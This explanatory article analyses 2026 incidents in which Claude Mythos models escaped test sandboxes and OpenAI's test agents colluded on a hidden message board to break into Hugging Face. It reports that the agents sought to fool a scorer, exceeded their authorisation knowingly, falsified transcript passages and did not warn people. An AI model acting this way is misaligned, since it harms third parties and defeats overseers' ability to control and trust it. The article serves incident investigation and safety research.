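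Some of Anthropic's training experiments may help explain why Mythos 5 read the evidence as it did. Anthropic had trained one version of the model on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where only accepting failure earned a reward. It released a version trained without these tasks, which employees found more usable, and now considers that choice a mistake. Anthropic later compared the released model with one trained from the same starting point on a wider set of such tasks. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), the released model averaged 4.1 and the other model 2.8. If learning when to give up also makes a model weigh evidence more fairly, that supports the view that the drive to finish the task was distorting Mythos 5's judgement, though Anthropic has not found a definite cause.

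Later models leave their sandboxes less often, but how much less depends on the test. Mythos 5.1 never tried to escape in Anthropic's September scenarios. In a later set of more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which the models could solve only by escaping, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39%, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted public version expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

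Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which trained the models. Its researchers relied heavily on language models to classify the results and sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, is investigating the four hacking incidents with access to Anthropic's staff and a wider set of transcripts. Järviniemi and colleagues are also sharing their transcripts with METR. As of early November 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings. It published a report on Anthropic's internal AI research on 5 November, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes that report as separate from the investigation.

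## The intrusion into Hugging Face: what the agents were trying to achieve

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their purpose was in doubt, whereas in the incidents with the Claude models the purpose was fairly clear and the doubt was about what the models took their circumstances to be. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI first reported that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test. OpenAI then let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine the agents' messages and transcripts. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the test's scorer worked.

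### The message board

The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a target program and one named vulnerability in it, which the agent has to use to retrieve a flag. Perhaps 30 to 40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible because the vulnerability gives no way to reach the flag.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Many of the agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July, one of them noticed that it could leave messages in the shared store that all the agents downloaded software from, and asked for help there. About 1,200 agents found this message board, and by the end of 13 July they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 95% of these agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

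Early on 11 July, an agent found a way to read private files on Hugging Face's servers. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in that period soon joined the attack. About 700 agents took part in all.

### Answers the agents already had

The agents could already work out the answers, which is the best evidence against the first account. Within an hour of the board's first message, one agent suggested a way to compute the flag for any task. Another agent, whose task was solvable, retrieved its real flag and confirmed that it matched the computed one. Cotra later said this took less than four hours from the start of the board. The attack began about two days later.

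The agents did not simply submit the computed flags, because they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained through the named vulnerability. They had concluded this from reading the ExploitGym paper. Agents that had already seen their computed flag called themselves "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to find where it first appeared. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the computed flags would have passed.

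The attack makes sense only if the agents falsely believed that the scorer evaluated their transcripts as well as the flag. They would then have needed to know how it evaluated transcripts, so that they could make a computed flag look legitimate. Had they believed that it checked only the flag, they would have had no use for stolen answers or information about the scorer. The belief also has the kind of history that Dennett requires of a false belief, because the paper describes a scorer of this sort.

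However, an agent that believed in the strict scorer might still have wanted to steal a solution, meaning a record of somebody reaching the flag through the vulnerability, so that it could do the same. Wijk and colleagues answer that many agents were already very confident that their task was impossible, and an impossible task has no solution to steal. This answer doesn't cover agents with solvable tasks, though Cotra says that the overwhelming majority on the board had impossible ones.

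The written reasoning points the same way but less decisively. A language model labelled the reasons it found in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
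| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the agents must have had both of the first two reasons, so the counts don't show which was the main one. When the model labeled each agent with a single main reason, it assigned about 60% to the scorer and about 30% to solutions or other runs. Some of the 30% may belong with the 60%, because records of other runs could also show how the scorer had scored those runs.

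The agent that coordinated much of the board's work hoped that Hugging Face might be supplying the test's target programs, because it could then have replaced them with easier ones. It sent other agents to look for a connection. When they found none, the coordinating agent seemed to lose interest in the attack, which is further evidence that it valued access to Hugging Face only as a means.

Many other agents may simply have joined whatever project was making progress. That would explain much of their behaviour almost as well as a wish to understand the scorer. The share of agents on the board that were attacking Hugging Face rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours of the breakthrough on 11 July. The agents had already wanted to understand the scorer for two days, so that purpose doesn't explain the timing. Agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped only to find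 something worth sharing. An investigator could test the two explanations by giving new agents a busy message board whose main project had no bearing on their scores, and seeing whether they joined the project.

### What the agents knew, and which of them declined

The test's instructions told the agents to use only the named vulnerability and said that any other approach would fail. Wijk and colleagues had a language model search between 10 and 30 transcripts for signs that the agents understood this. The agents often wrote that their own actions or those of others were unintended. The search found no agent that had concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One wrote: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it".

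Checking against "never knowingly exceed your permission" can therefore show a breach by the agents that wrote such things before attacking, whereas the same check gave no verdict for Claude Mythos 5. A few dozen transcripts can't show that all 700 agents breached the norm, since some may have joined without considering whether they were exceeding their permission.

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that declined to take any part in the attack. It worked out that another agent had probably uploaded harmful datasets to Hugging Face, judged this malicious and decided to keep away. A second agent had obtained a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided on ethical grounds not to do either, but kept using stolen credentials. Other agents on the board also never joined the attack, but they may have been busy with something else or reached the end of their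 runs rather than refused.

In another case, the agents held back from something much milder than the attack. One of them considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask politely for access, and asked the board for consent. The agent that had found the way into Hugging Face's servers vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent obeyed. The agents could evidently recognise a limit and keep to it, which makes it harder to excuse the attack as a failure to understand that limits applied.

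None of the agents tried to warn a person. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six in which an agent considered it. One agent wrote "We can notify? No user." Another decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Some posted their concerns on the message board instead. Cotra points out that the agents had internet access by then and could have sent an email.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* notes that closer study of alarming behaviour has usually turned up a benign explanation. Here it turned up a different bad purpose. The agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how to defeat a check designed to catch them cheating, rather than to steal answers. As far as they knew, they could already pass without doing the work if they got past that check.

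### Whose purpose counts

An agent in the attack had its own task from OpenAI, but it might also have been carrying out an assignment from a coordinating agent, as part of a project that hundreds of agents shared. A group of agents can also have a purpose, if that purpose predicts their actions better than their separate tasks do.

The board's projects pass this test fairly well. The agent that founded the board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget, which became the main coordinator. The coordinator sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that originated with the coordinator. Some agents set up experiments that could produce results about the scorer only after their own runs had ended. An agent concerned only with its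 own score would have had no reason to set up such experiments.

But the group was far from unified. Its main coordinator had a narrower interest in Hugging Face than most of the attackers did, and other agents directed the attack. Agents duplicated one another's work, overwrote shared files and ignored requests to wait. If we assume the group wanted to fool the scorer, we can predict well what most agents worked on, but only poorly what any one of them did next.

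The level matters for a purpose restriction. Take the rule "enter other systems only to solve the exercise", and apply it to an agent that the coordinator sent into Hugging Face to look for the target programs:

| Level | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The assignment | Report any connection between Hugging Face and the target programs | No verdict |
| The group's project | Get the scorer to accept the results of cheating | Breach |
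| The task as OpenAI set it | Reach the flag through the named vulnerability | No breach |

A reviewer could easily make the mistake in the last row. The task describes what OpenAI wanted from the agent, and it is the standard for judging the agent's purpose, not evidence of what that purpose was. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) correctly compares the agents' actions with their tasks when it calls the actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

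The rule should apply to the furthest purpose that the agent knew it was serving, whether that was its assignment, the whole project, or something in between. If a check stopped at the assignment, a coordinator could get any forbidden project past it by dividing the work into small enough jobs. If a check went beyond what the agent knew, it would blame an agent that the coordinator had misled, like a hospital blaming a clerk for sending a record to a physician who had lied about why he needed it. In this incident, the agents usually knew what the project was for. Messages on the board openly discussed cheating, and the coordinator said what it hoped to do with the target programs when it gave the order to look for them.

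This leaves a gap when no member of a group knows enough to be in breach. An operator can fill it by also checking the group's messages and actions as a single record. A breach in that record would justify closing the board, even if the operator couldn't attribute the forbidden purpose to any one agent.

The rule also needs careful wording. Some agents on the board communicated without permission, but they did so to help one another look for the intended solutions to the exercises. A rule that allowed an agent to act only for its *own* task would forbid this help along with the cheating.

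### Sacrifice and the language of motives

Several of the board's experiments put the agent that ran them at risk of failing its own task. Agents recruited volunteers for these experiments, sometimes under pressure, and the volunteers wrote about helping the "collective". Wijk and colleagues describe this as altruism, but two other explanations fit many of the same cases.

The volunteers may have had little to lose. Recruiters looked for agents that were poisoned or had almost used up their budgets. One volunteer had a large budget left but thought it was poisoned, and reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". The volunteers may also have been following orders. One reasoned, "We should obey collective." An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have treated other agents' requests as instructions.

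An agent that still expects to pass provides a better test of altruism. The agent that first proposed the experiments on the scorer nearly fit that description. Near the end of its run, it had a riskier version ready. It estimated that the experiment might well ruin its submission and that the others would learn little new from it, and it removed the experiment minutes before submitting. This is consistent with an agent that gives some weight to the others' success and more to its own, but also with one that helps only when it has little to lose.

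In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra*, released after the report, Cotra thinks it would be silly not to speak of the agents' motives at all, though critics of psychological vocabulary in AI research would be wary of words such as "sacrifice". She grants that the agents' drives are in many ways alien. But developers first train these models to imitate human writing, which is where concepts such as sacrifice come from, and then use reinforcement learning to make them pursue goals resourcefully. The agents also held several detailed hypotheses about how the scorer worked, tested them, and made backup plans for each.

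She distinguishes habits from plans. OpenAI's report suggests that earlier training included similar message boards and may have rewarded their use, which would explain why the agents used this one so eagerly. Training can't have rewarded the whole plan, since the agents had never attacked Hugging Face before. The distinction helps in checking compliance, because an agent that posts to a message board out of habit may have no further purpose, whereas the work on the scorer consisted of steps that made sense only as part of a plan.

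Three features of the agents' motives worried Cotra more than earlier cases of cheating had. The agents pursued projects that would have taken days or weeks to bring any benefit. They worked for others' benefit as well as their own. They often sought better internet access or wider knowledge because it might be useful later, without a specific use in mind. This third feature makes purposes harder to infer, because an agent that gathers general-purpose resources behaves much the same whatever it wants them for.

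She also doubts that the test's hacking theme led the agents to misbehave. OpenAI described another agent that lacked a tool it needed for a biology task, and it too broke out of its test environment and cheated. The two tasks had little in common except that the agents couldn't complete them. If being given an impossible task was the cause, removing such tasks or letting agents report them without penalty might have prevented the attack, but hiding the test's answers more carefully would not have. Anthropic's internal research model abandoned its broken task every time when it had a command for doing so, which is some support for letting agents report impossible tasks.

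### What the investigators could not check

The investigators' picture of the incident depended heavily on which transcripts they had. They began with about 285, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion and which covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. The large projects behind the attack became clear only on a third visit, when the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts. A sample selected for signs of a break-in is a poor guide to the purpose of the break-in, since it leaves out much of what the agents were doing beforehand. To test the larger set, Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the board and looked in the set for the agents that had sent them. They found the senders of 99. They estimate that the set covers a bit over 90% of the activity on the board.

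Nobody could read that much text in six days, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues can't rule out that it misled them. The investigators had no time to closely inspect the counts of reasons for joining, which come from this analysis. The argument from the computed flags is more reliable because it is based on what the agents under investigation posted and when.

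The agents had falsified passages about actions and their results in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, but the investigators could have missed subtler ones. A separate search found no agent planning to disguise its written reasoning, the part of a transcript that bears most directly on an agent's purpose.

The most serious gap is that the investigators could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said its researchers no longer had access to it either. All the evidence about the agents' purposes therefore comes from what they happened to do and write, and none comes from experiments that changed their conditions. The obvious experiment would have been to tell the agents, truthfully, that the scorer checked only the flag. An agent that wanted to get past the scorer should then have submitted its computed flag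 and left Hugging Face alone. Researchers could still try this with GPT-5.6 Sol, though it accounted for only about 5% of the agents and might respond differently.

OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May and went on to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. It could redact any non-public information and allowed at most 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so many of the published quotations are paraphrases. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. In the METR edition of the report, they add that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of their judgement calls about drafting and redaction.

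### METR's questions for future investigations

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, had already argued that existing ways of reporting incidents were not sufficient for understanding what agents do. On 28 July 2026, the day before the investigators reached their agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate after an incident. The Decoder summarises the questions that METR wants answered. Some are about the misbehaviour itself:

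- Which models were involved, in what conditions, and with what safeguards?
- How did the agent's reasoning change over the course of the incident?
- Did the agent take active steps to deceive people, and did several instances collude?
- Would it have done something worse in other circumstances?

METR's other questions are whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies would reliably address what caused it.

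The investigation of the Hugging Face incident covered most of the first group. It left out whether the agents would have done worse, and all the questions about causes. METR's list of the access that investigators need shows why:

| Access that METR proposes | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved, in similar situations | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments to reconstruct them | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
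| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searching the training data for similar incidents | Outside the scope |
| Retraining without parts of the data, for the most thorough investigations | Outside the scope |

Being able to run the models matters most for inferring a purpose, because investigators could then change the conditions. Searching the training data would help with a different problem. It might show that training had rewarded agents for joining any busy message board, which would give investigators less reason to think that every agent that joined the attack chose to do so in order to learn about the scorer.

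METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner. Developers would have to keep the models and records intact in the meantime. In October 2026, METR added that AI systems had started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and that developers should protect the tools that record agents' actions as security-critical infrastructure.
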